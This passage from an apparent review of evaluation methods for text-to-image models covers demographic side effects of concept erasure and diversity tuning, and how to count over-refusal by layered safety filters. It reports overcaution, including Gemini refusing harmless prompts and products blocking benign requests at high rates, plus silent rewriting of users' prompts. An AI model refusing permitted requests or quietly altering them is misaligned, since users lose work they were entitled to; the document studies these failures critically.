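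Discarding uncertain images can also create a false shift. Suppose a model draws 50 women and 50 men, and the judge discards 20 of the women because hats or hair partly hide their faces. The measured share of women falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. An intervention that changes clothing or camera angles could alter how many images the judge discards without changing who the model draws. Evaluators should report the share of discarded images for each model.

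Ethnicity is harder still, because studies use different categories. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier with seven groups, including Middle Eastern, Latino and Southeast Asian. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) used only four: African, East Asian, Indian and Western. A picture labeled Middle Eastern in the first study has no obvious category in the second, so their percentages aren't comparable. Both papers treat gender as either male or female.

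Finally, the evaluator needs a reference share. Suppose the base model shows women in 30 percent of its pictures of doctors and the treated model in 50 percent. This is a 20-point side effect relative to the base model, but an improvement if the reference is an even split. Using the training data or the real medical workforce as the reference would give different results. To measure a side effect, the best reference is the share of women among the base model's images that don't show the target.

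The formula can hide changes too. Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training images were:

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Here $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. If an evaluator used the same formula to compare a treated model with its base model, a shift from 40 to 60 percent women would score zero, although a fifth of the pictures had changed. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations where the imbalance reversed direction. Averaging over occupations can also hide changes, because a loss of women among CEOs can cancel out a gain among nurses.

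### Gender and ethnicity after concept erasure

Concept erasure could also change who appears, even when the erased concept has nothing to do with people. Wei and colleagues tested this in EMMA with the similarity gap mentioned earlier, which is positive when neutral pictures look more like pictures of men than of women. They used 15 sets of prompts. Each set described one activity, such as pouring batter into a pan, in separate prompts for a person, a woman and a man. They generated ten images from each prompt.

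The ethnicity test used ten sets of prompts and compared similarity to pictures of white people with similarity to pictures of Black or Asian people. The table shows the scores calculated with CLIP. Each range covers five kinds of target: objects, celebrities, artistic styles, unsafe content and logos.

| | Male rather than female | White rather than Black | White rather than Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
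| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| ESD | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.024 to 0.028 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.000 to 0.012 | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.028 |
| UCE | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.029 to 0.039 | 0.018 to 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.026 to 0.037 | 0.020 to 0.028 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| FMN | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.027 to 0.035 | 0.037 to 0.042 |

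ESD's published gender bias score rose for all five kinds of target, but its ethnic bias scores were equal to the base model's or lower. These results support only the gender part of Wei and colleagues' conclusion that ESD consistently amplified both gender and ethnic bias. SSIM did not clearly rise for erased objects, as mentioned earlier, or for the other kinds of target. FMN reduced all three scores for every kind of target, while the other methods gave mixed results.

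The score can increase even if the model doesn't draw more men. Suppose a neutral picture is typically 0.02 more similar to pictures of the gender it shows than to pictures of the other. If 75 percent of the neutral pictures show men, the score is 0.75 × 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.01. If an erasure then makes the model's men and women look more different, so that the gap in similarity grows to 0.04, the score doubles to 0.02 even though 75 percent of the pictures still show men.

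Wei and colleagues respond to doubts about such small numbers with examples. After ESD erased "cat", pictures of two people riding an elephant looked much more like the pictures of two men than those of two women. That is a striking change for an edit aimed at cats, but a few chosen examples can't show how common such changes are. Counting the men and women in all the neutral pictures would measure this more directly. The paper also gives no margins of error for the scores.

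The paper suggests that more training during erasure causes larger shifts, because ESD and Concept Ablation use the most training steps. However, UCE uses no training steps, and it had the highest score in the last column of any method applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erasure might also reduce a stereotype, since *I-CARE* found that erasing concepts can weaken associations between those that remain.

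### Changing the mix on purpose

Developers sometimes deliberately change who appears in images to counter stereotypes. The side effects in this case are changes to images where the prompt or the facts already determined who should appear.

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E that applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't give the percentages behind that ratio. If the ratio compares two percentages, the first was at most about 8 percent, but the rise could have been from 8 to 96 percent or from 0.5 to 6. The ratio also measures only the intended effect, not any effect on prompts that should have stayed as they were.

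OpenAI described some side effects of diversifying the people in DALL·E 3's images. ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before they reached the image model, and after an early trial, OpenAI tuned it to describe more diverse people. In one test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper changed both the man and the blurred background. In another, the rewrite of a prompt about tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. OpenAI also warned that the mix of people it chose may not match the population of any culture or region.

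OpenAI scored how well ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts followed the company's guidelines. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having a second language model rewrite the prompts again raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0 because it was faster and simpler. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and they combine several tasks, so they don't show how often the rewriting added unwanted people or details.

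Google had the same problem much more publicly in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics accused the company of misrepresenting the race of historical figures. The images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

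The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog wouldn't see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say how the tuning worked or how often it failed.

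If Google had tested only prompts for football players or people walking dogs, the tuning could have appeared to work perfectly. To find the failure, Google would have needed separate results for prompts that state who should appear, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and for prompts where the historical context determines who should appear. Raghavan promised that Google would test the feature extensively before restoring it.

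Wan and colleagues built a test for the historical cases that covers 756 groups of people in real events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. The researchers asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of each group, with and without an added instruction about diversity. A classifier then labeled each of seven racial groups as present or absent. Without the instruction, 64.9 percent of the labels matched the historical record. With it, 56.4 to 56.6 percent did, depending on the wording, or about six more wrong labels for every ten images. The results for gender are less reliable, because all four published scores for one of the instructions are identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which may be a copying error.

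When Wan and colleagues had a language model look up the history on Wikipedia and add it to the prompt, the match rose to between 68.6 and 69.5 percent, even though the prompt still asked for diversity. This suggests that asking for a range of people doesn't have to cause historical errors. It also shows that DALL·E 3 made many mistakes without the diversity instruction, so a tester who looked only at images made with the instruction would have blamed it for errors it didn't cause.

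The benchmark in *Beyond Overcorrection* tests for both missing groups and incorrect ones, using 20 prompts that should show a range of people, 20 with a fixed gender and 20 with a fixed race. Its recall score is the share of expected groups that appear, so a model that draws only male CEOs has a recall of 50 percent for gender. Its precision score is the share of groups in the images that are correct, so a model's precision falls if it draws female popes.

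Most of the nine generators tested had high precision but low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision than the others, because it sometimes changed a person's gender or race when the prompt had already settled it. The researchers tried several ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5 more diverse. Adding random gender and race terms to every prompt caused errors like Firefly's. The best results came from a language model that decided which attributes the prompt left open and then rewrote the prompt accordingly.

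There are only 60 prompts, so a few debatable labels could affect these rankings. For example, the list of prompts with a fixed race includes "Olympic medal winner", although people of every race have won medals. Both benchmarks also score only finished pictures, so neither could have detected Gemini's other fault, which was refusing requests.

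## How are harmless requests that get blocked or rewritten counted?

A refused request leaves no picture to score, so the image measures described so far can't detect refusals. Evaluators instead send harmless requests through the whole product and count how many don't return the right picture. Refusing or blocking a request that the developer's policy allows is called over-refusal.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful, and a product's filters catch 95 percent of harmful requests and block 2 percent of harmless ones. For 10,000 requests, the results are as follows.

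| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

About two-thirds of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the filters handle 98 percent of harmless requests correctly. If $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful requests that the filters catch, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that they block, the harmless share of all blocks is

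$$\frac{(1-h)f}{(1-h)f + hs}$$

If 10 percent of requests were harmful, only 16 percent of the same filters' blocks would be mistaken. A developer could therefore report a much lower share of mistaken blocks by testing on a set with a higher proportion of harmful prompts. The share of harmless requests that are blocked, 2 percent, doesn't depend on that mix, so it is a better measure of the side effect.

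### Which layer blocked the request?

A request to a commercial image generator passes through several checks. In GPT-4o's image generator, as OpenAI describes it, the chat model can refuse to start the image tool. If the tool starts, classifiers check the text and any uploaded picture. Once the tool has made an image, more classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies check it before the user sees it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which check caused a refusal.

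Turning on these layers one at a time can show which of them causes false blocks. OpenAI ran its tests once with only the prompt and output checks, and once with the chat model's refusals added. The table converts OpenAI's published scores into error rates, and each arrow goes from the rate without the chat model's refusals to the rate with them.

| Source of the test prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
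|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automatic generation | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model raised over-refusal by 8.5 percentage points and reduced unsafe output by 1.6 points. Over-refusal rose more on the 1,266 of those prompts about violent, abusive or hateful imagery (from 8.3 to 20.5 percent) than on the 364 about erotic content (from 8.8 to 11.6 percent). A developer who wanted fewer false refusals would probably gain the most by changing how the chat model handles violence.

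The outside testers were trying to get around the safeguards, so the harmless requests among their prompts were probably close to the policy's limits. The 0.7 percent rate is probably closer to what users experience, although the prompts behind it also came from safety-related categories. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the test prompts its policy allowed. If 14.4 percent is a share of all prompts and only half were allowed, the over-refusal rate among allowed requests would be 28.8 percent.

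This test can't separate the prompt check from the output check. It also switches the layers on in only one order, which matters because two layers often block the same request. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough detail to measure this overlap for correct blocks. In standard mode, a grader judged that 685 of 3,112 images made from adversarial prompts broke the policy, and OpenAI recorded which checks caught them.

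| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 |

The prompt check adds 529 catches if it comes first, but only 60 if the image check is already on. False blocks could overlap in the same way. Removing a layer that wrongly blocks 100 harmless requests might let only ten of them through, because another layer would block the rest. To measure this overlap, a developer can run the same harmless requests through every layer and record each decision without letting any layer stop the process.

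The Images 2.0 card gives no over-refusal rate, and one can't be calculated from its main result. OpenAI reports that 99.1 percent of the adversarial prompts led to a safe output, meaning that the image either complied with the policy or the filters blocked it. If the filters had also blocked all 2,427 images that the grader found acceptable, the result would still be 99.1 percent.

Each layer's refusal rate should also be calculated from the prompts that reached that layer. In a test of DALL·E 3 with 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent of all prompts and the image component refused 29.0 percent. Because ChatGPT had already removed a third of the prompts, the image component refused about 44 percent of those it received, a higher rate than ChatGPT's.

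Checks on uploaded images need their own tests, because tests that use only text prompts miss their errors. At its launch, GPT-4o's image generator did not allow users to edit photorealistic pictures of children, and a classifier decided whether an upload showed a child or an adult. In OpenAI's test with 919 photorealistic adults, the classifier correctly identified only 77.6 percent. OpenAI had tuned it to treat unclear cases as children, so users probably could not have edited pictures of many of the others.

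Refusals can also vary between attempts. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the models tested, some refusals disappeared on a second attempt, while others continued until the testers explained that the content was fictional. If a product randomly refuses each harmless prompt 30 percent of the time, a user who tries three times has less than a 3 percent chance of getting nothing. If it always refuses the same 30 percent of harmless prompts, retrying them doesn't help. Evaluators should send each prompt several times and report both the first result and how often repeats succeed.

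### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Most ordinary prompts are too innocuous to reveal much about a filter. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky, in nine categories such as privacy, violence and sexual content. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

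The researchers started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn these into image requests and write variations. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too strange, Gemini wrote new prompts from instructions and examples.

Gemini then removed prompts that it classified as harmful, such as one that asked for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. Because Gemini was checking its own output, people also labelled 100 prompts from each category. In every category, they agreed with more than 92 percent of Gemini's "harmless" labels. A few refusals in the results may therefore be correct responses to harmful prompts.

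Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicates, sent each remaining prompt eight times to another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only the prompts that it refused often enough. This makes the test better at finding over-refusal, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users get blocked.

For the main comparison, Cheng and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each category and had Gemini write a harmful version of each. After checks, 1,785 harmful prompts remained. A "safe response" in the table is either a refusal or an image that at least two of three vision-language models judged harmless.

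| | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 (API) | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 (ChatGPT website) | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The DALL·E 3 website refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, though the two presumably share an image model. For prompts about individuals' privacy, the website refused 88 percent and the API refused 7.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website has stricter filters. A refusal rate for "DALL·E 3" means little unless the evaluator says which product they tested and when.

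Safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 and describe a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. They seem to have counted each model's result in each of four broad categories as a separate point, since recalculating it that way gives about 0.91. Across the five model averages in the table, the correlation is only 0.7, and it falls to 0.4 without Stable Diffusion, which hardly refuses anything. The high correlation is therefore partly due to subjects that most filters block strictly, such as nudity, and to one model with very weak filtering.

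A single filter involves a trade-off, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. But a better filter can reduce over-refusal without losing safety. Through its API, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and responded safely to more harmful ones. While developing DALL·E 3, OpenAI improved the training of its racy-image classifier. On one internal test, the share of harmless images it flagged fell from 22.3 to 10.4 percent, while the share of racy images it caught barely changed, from 88.9 to 88.1 percent.

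Refusing a harmless prompt isn't always a mistake, because the resulting image may still be harmful. Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted nearly all the harmless prompts, but the judges found harmful content in the results for 10.8 percent of them. An output check that blocks such an image is working correctly. FLUX1.1-Pro relies on a check of the finished picture, so some of its refusals may be correct. An outside evaluator can't tell whether they are, because the product never shows the blocked image.

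### Pairs that differ only in the forbidden feature

In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5 percent of the harmless prompts but 58.4 percent of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3's website also refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. One refused harmless prompt described a video game in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. The harmful version, which was accepted, described people in a dimly lit warehouse marking such routes on a map.

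These results suggest serious faults in the filters, as Cheng and colleagues say, but the two prompts differ in too many ways to show what triggered the refusal. It could have been the word "strategically", the mention of a player or something else. A stricter test would use matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden feature. The evaluator can then sort the results into four kinds.

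| Harmful version | Harmless version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Allowed | The filter responds to the forbidden feature |
| Blocked | Blocked | The filter responds to something the two share |
| Allowed | Allowed | The filter misses the feature |
| Allowed | Blocked | The filter responds to some other difference |

Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 such pairs of images in *SafetyPairs*. They started with unsafe pictures and descriptions of what made them unsafe. GPT-4o wrote an instruction to change only that feature, and an image editor applied it. For example, an edit might remove a weapon or blood and keep the rest of the scene.

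GPT-4o checked the edits by answering yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same, and 72 percent of the edits failed. The researchers then inspected the rest and rejected 23 percent of those. Without these checks, many pairs would differ in more than the forbidden feature.

Eight vision-language models then received each picture with a written policy and had to decide whether the picture broke it. They were right 58 to 73 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The published scores also make it possible to calculate how often each model flagged a harmless picture:

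| | Unsafe pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (14B) | 20.9% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | about 13% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 64.2% | about 18% |
| QwenVL (3B) | 61.7% | about 22% |

InternVL3 seems to have the smallest side effect of the four models, but only because it flags so little. The models' most common error was to call both pictures in a pair safe, followed by calling both unsafe. Helbling and colleagues found that one model, LLaVA 1.5, made more errors on pairs that its image encoder represented as nearly identical. When an encoder represents a toy and a weapon almost identically, a stricter threshold would tend to block both.

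Only the harmless picture in each pair is edited, so a filter might respond to traces of the editing rather than to the missing feature. Evaluators could check this by making a neutral edit to the unsafe picture too. The eight models are general-purpose judges rather than product filters, so a developer would have to run the pairs through its own system.

### False flags for women and men

Nudity classifiers are among the oldest safety filters, and several audits have compared their mistakes on pictures of women and men. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers, including the safety checker built into a popular version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. That checker compares an image's CLIP features with those of 17 unsafe concepts and returns a black picture if any match is too close.

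The auditors used more than 22,000 harmless photographs from two collections. Every classifier flagged photographs of women more often than photographs of men. The largest gap was 17.9 percentage points, for a CLIP-based classifier released with the dataset LAION-5B. On the collection where that gap was found, the classifier's overall false-positive rate was 7.5 percent. If that rate covers the same photographs as the gender comparison, the classifier flagged about 19 percent of the photographs of women and about 1 percent of the photographs of men. It flagged only one of 11,685 photographs without people.

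If a generator draws equal numbers of women and men, and a filter with those error rates checks the results, women would make up only 45 percent of the pictures that users receive.

Some of the gap could come from differences in clothing or pose, although Leu and colleagues report that most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. They also analysed which pixels influenced the classifiers and found that women's faces contributed to the false flags. Comparing pictures of a woman and a man in the same clothes and pose would measure the effect of gender more directly. The audit had no suitable set of unsafe images, so it can't show how many more of them a less strict classifier would miss.

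*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three other classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which the paper counted as safe.

| | False flags, women | False flags, men | Pornographic images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

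NudeNet and Private Detector flagged women significantly more often than men, but OpenNSFW2 did not. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the artworks, and 75 of those showed a woman, partly because the collection had about four times as many female nudes as male ones. Whether these flags count as mistakes depends on the product's policy, since all of them would be correct under a ban on all nudity.

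The same bias can affect evaluations that use a nudity classifier to measure how sexualised a model's images are. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) uses one to compare generated pictures of women and men, and warns that such classifiers may flag women more often. If an intervention increased the share of women in the images, the measured rate of sexual content could rise even if the women were dressed as before.

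### Requests that come back changed

A product can also return a picture that isn't what the user asked for. In an example from DALL·E 3's system card, ChatGPT changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "a political leader on a beach in Hawaii" before passing the request on. When the policy forbids pictures of public figures, this change is intended. But the same step might alter a request for a picture of a fictional character who shares a politician's name, and a count of refusals would treat that as a success because the user still got a picture. Rewriting requests to make the people in images more diverse can cause similar errors.

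Later stages can change the result too. DALL·E 3's step for regenerating racy pictures may also replace harmless ones that its classifier wrongly flags. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, the thinking mode learned to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's adversarial test, 6.7 percent of this mode's images violated the policy before filtering, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. OpenAI doesn't report how often thinking mode mistakenly changes harmless requests.

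Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rephrase harmless prompts to avoid refusals, then checked by hand whether the new prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts about illegal activities, refusals on DALL·E 3's website fell from 74 to 3 percent, but only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. If success requires both an image and a prompt that kept its meaning, the success rate was between 41 and 44 percent. This is higher than the 26 percent before rewriting, but far below the 97 percent found by counting refusals alone.

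For sexual content on FLUX1.1-Pro, it is unclear whether rewriting prompts helped. Refusals fell from 62.0 to 41.9 percent, and 66.2 percent of the prompts kept their meaning. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 24 and 58 percent of prompts both kept their meaning and got through, compared with the 38 percent that got through before rewriting.

To detect silent changes, a judge should compare the returned image with the user's original prompt, not the rewritten one. Developers can also run the same prompts with rewriting switched off. Outsiders can sometimes only ask the system not to rewrite. Cheng and colleagues added an instruction to their DALL·E 3 prompts to use them exactly as written, but could not enforce it.

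### Why blocked requests must stay in the average

Many evaluations compare quality only on the images a product returns, which can make a filter seem to improve the generator. Suppose a base model gets 95 percent of 800 easy prompts right and 60 percent of 200 difficult ones. A developer then adds a filter that blocks half the difficult prompts at random and leaves the generator unchanged.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
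|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images returned | 1,000 | 900 |
| Correct images | 880 | 820 |
| Correct share of returned images | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Correct share of all requests | 88.0% | 82.0% |

The score for returned images rises by about 3 points because the remaining prompts are easier, but users receive 60 fewer correct pictures. Using the same prompts and seeds wouldn't solve this problem if the evaluator discarded blocked images from only one side of the comparison.

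Blocks can also change how much each subject counts in an average. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests cultural knowledge with 50 subjects in each of six categories, including architecture and people. Suppose a product returned 90 percent of the requested images of architecture but only 30 percent of the requested images of people. In a simple average of the returned images from these two categories, architecture would count for 75 percent and people for 25 percent, so a model that was good at architecture and bad at people would get too high a score.

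The remedy is to decide before the test that every request gets an outcome, including those that are blocked. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card already does this for adversarial prompts, sorting the results into safe images, blocks and unsafe images shown. For harmless prompts, the useful categories are a correct image, an incorrect or altered image, and no image. In the example with 1,000 requests, the paired comparison would then show 60 losses and no gains. The other 40 blocked prompts would count as failures for both versions, because the base model also got them wrong.

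Measures such as FID and the CLIP score have no natural value for a missing image. If a filter returns black pictures and the evaluator leaves them in, they can make the FID much worse even though the generator works normally. It is better to calculate these scores only for prompts where both versions returned an image, and to report the block rate beside them. In the example, this would correctly show that the generator's quality did not change and that the 10 percent block rate accounts for the entire loss.

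## What can still mislead when prompts and seeds match?

Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompts and seeds through a base model and a copy treated to erase the concept "cat", and the treated model draws far fewer tigers. The drop could come from the erasure itself, a badly chosen retain set, or simply an hour of extra training. Matched seeds can't separate these causes. They also can't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's images, or a filter that removes difficult prompts from only one model's results.

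*I-CARE* is the best source for studying these problems because it tests far more pairs of concepts than earlier work and its researchers describe their own mistakes.

### One hundred erasures, one hundred tests

Benitez Pereira and colleagues use the word "interference" for unintended damage to related concepts that a model should have kept. They measure it for one pair of concepts at a time. If $q(j, m_0)$ is the quality of the base model's images of concept $j$, and $q(j, m_i)$ is their quality after the erasure of concept $i$, then the interference of $i$ with $j$ is

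$$I(i,j) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{\text{seeds}} \big[q(j, m_0) - q(j, m_i)\big]$$

where $S$ is the number of seeds. Their results give the change in the score instead, so negative numbers there mean damage. They use five measures of change, and consider the CLIP score the most meaningful.

They chose 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, such as a football field and an abbey. They used three methods to erase each concept separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated four images of each of the 100 concepts in the same group with each resulting model. UCE edits the weights directly. SPARE trains the model to draw a replacement when a prompt names the target. MUNBa treats removing the target and keeping everything else as two sides of a bargaining problem. The experiment produced 900 erased models and 360,000 images.

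With so many pairs, the researchers could check whether erasing a concept does more damage to similar concepts. They measured similarity by comparing the concepts' names, the base model's pictures of them, the activity they cause inside the model, and listed attributes such as a person's occupation. No measure predicted damage well across all tasks and methods, and a regression that combined several did no better than the best single one. One of the clearer results was a correlation of −0.28 for scenes erased with SPARE. Scenes more similar to the erased one changed more, but similarity accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation.

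How well similarity predicted side effects varied a lot between individual erasures. After UCE erased "giant schnauzer", the four other breeds that lost the most were the four most similar to it, and two of them lost more than the schnauzer itself. But after SPARE replaced an indoor ice rink with the moon, a boxing ring was damaged more than a waterfall, even though the waterfall was more similar to the rink by the researchers' measure.

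This seems to contradict Saha and colleagues, who found that concepts near the target suffer more. *SELECT* (2025), which studies the choice of replacement, also concludes that the damage is concentrated around the target. But the same data can support both findings, because Saha and colleagues plotted average accuracy at each distance, while Benitez Pereira and colleagues tried to predict individual pairs. If similarity and damage both follow bell curves across the 9,900 pairs of scenes, a correlation of 0.28 means that average damage in the most similar tenth and the least similar tenth differs by almost one standard deviation. That trend would be obvious on a chart, but similarity would still poorly predict the damage to any particular scene.

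Other results also suggest this weaker pattern. For 56 of the 100 scenes erased with SPARE, the most similar scene was among the five most damaged, compared with about 5 of 100 expected by chance. With MUNBa, the number was barely above chance. The choice of concepts probably matters too, because a correlation usually weakens when one of the variables covers a narrower range. Saha and colleagues' test includes concepts ranging from a differently coloured version of the same object to something completely unrelated, while *I-CARE* compares a dog breed only with other dog breeds.

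Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, had more success with prediction. They recorded a layer's activity inside Stable Diffusion for many prompts and estimated how much each target's range of activity overlaps with that of its neighbours. The overlap was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". After an aggressive method called STEREO erased each target, the score for preserving neighbours was only 1.8 for dog but 32.0 for castle, and between these two, targets with more overlap had lower scores. Overlap therefore predicts which targets will damage their neighbours most when erased. It doesn't predict which of 99 other breeds will be damaged most, so the two studies are compatible.

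Benitez Pereira and colleagues also found that some erasures seemed to improve similar concepts. In 2.7 percent of cases, greater similarity on at least one of the four similarity measures went with a significantly better CLIP score. If they used the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05, chance would produce this result in about 2.5 percent of cases for each measure when similarity had no effect. These improvements may therefore be due to chance.

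### When one method erases more than another

A method that barely removes its target will usually have little effect on anything else, so a method may rank well on side effects only because it is weak. In *RASteer* (2026), raising the steering strength from 1.5 to 4 lowered accuracy on the concepts to be kept from 99.3 to 98.1 percent for individual subjects, such as cartoon characters, and from 99.0 to 93.3 percent for artistic styles. An evaluator who treated these two settings as different methods would conclude that one was almost six points better at preserving styles.

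Wang and colleagues argue that some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a method reduces the target to at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the images for every possible prompt. Under their assumptions, the average change $\gamma$ in the model's internal activity for other concepts must satisfy

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the overlap between the target and other concepts, and $L$ limits how sharply the pictures can respond to a change in activity. The estimated overlap is 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle", so at equal strength and with the same $L$, erasing horses requires at least three times as much change. The formula covers internal activity rather than finished pictures, so it doesn't prove that the donkeys must look worse, and the experiments are better evidence for that.

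Benitez Pereira and colleagues recommend equalization, which means adjusting each method until all of them remove the target about equally well, and then comparing the damage. They tried this by hand for people and scenes, choosing settings for UCE first, then tuning MUNBa to match it, and then tuning SPARE to match both. For dog breeds, they skipped equalization and used each method's best settings.

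Equalization only partly worked. The methods still differed greatly in how well they removed people and scenes, though the differences were smaller than for dogs. One likely reason is that the researchers tested the settings on just five concepts from one task, then used them for hundreds of other concepts.

The way the researchers tuned the methods is a more serious problem. They tried to match the change in CLIP score on the concepts to be kept as well as on the target, but damage to the concepts to be kept is what they wanted to compare. Had the tuning succeeded completely, the methods would have shown equal damage on the tuning concepts whatever their real differences. The researchers also gave SPARE harsher settings, partly because early trials suggested that it interfered less than MUNBa, and they had it replace people with children and dogs with cats, which made the damage easier to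 see. UCE then appeared less damaging than SPARE, which may be true at equal strength, but these choices could also have produced that result. MUNBa's much larger losses are harder to explain this way.

A better design runs every method at several strengths and compares the damage at the same level of removal. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Target still appears | Loss on other concepts |
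|---|---|---|
| Method A, default setting | 40% | 3 points |
| Method A, stronger setting | 10% | 14 points |
| Method B, default setting | 10% | 9 points |

Method A looks gentler at the default settings, but it does more damage once it removes as much as method B.

Comparisons of side effects can mislead if the test of removal is too easy. When Wang and colleagues erased "horse" with ESD, the model stopped drawing horses for prompts that named them, but still drew them for prompts that mentioned only a jockey or a racetrack. It could also still draw donkeys. STEREO removed most of the horses from the indirect prompts, but ruined the model's ability to draw donkeys. An evaluator who tested only prompts containing the word "horse" might conclude that the two methods were equally strong and that STEREO did needless damage. Across five erased concepts, the concept still appeared for 3.5 percent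 of indirect prompts with STEREO and 24.5 percent with another method, SEOT. Their scores for preserving neighbouring concepts were 18.0 and 85.1, respectively.

### What the retain set protects

Many erasure methods train on a retain set while removing the target. Changing that set can matter more than changing the method. Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" with SPARE three times, once with their default retain set, once with only sports scenes in the set, and once with no sports scenes. The table gives the change in CLIP score.

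| Scene | Default set | Sports only | No sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (the target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor basketball court | −13.0 | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Rainforest | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Ocean | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Abbey | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
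| Oast house | −1.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Pharmacy | +3.3 | −1.4 | +0.3 |

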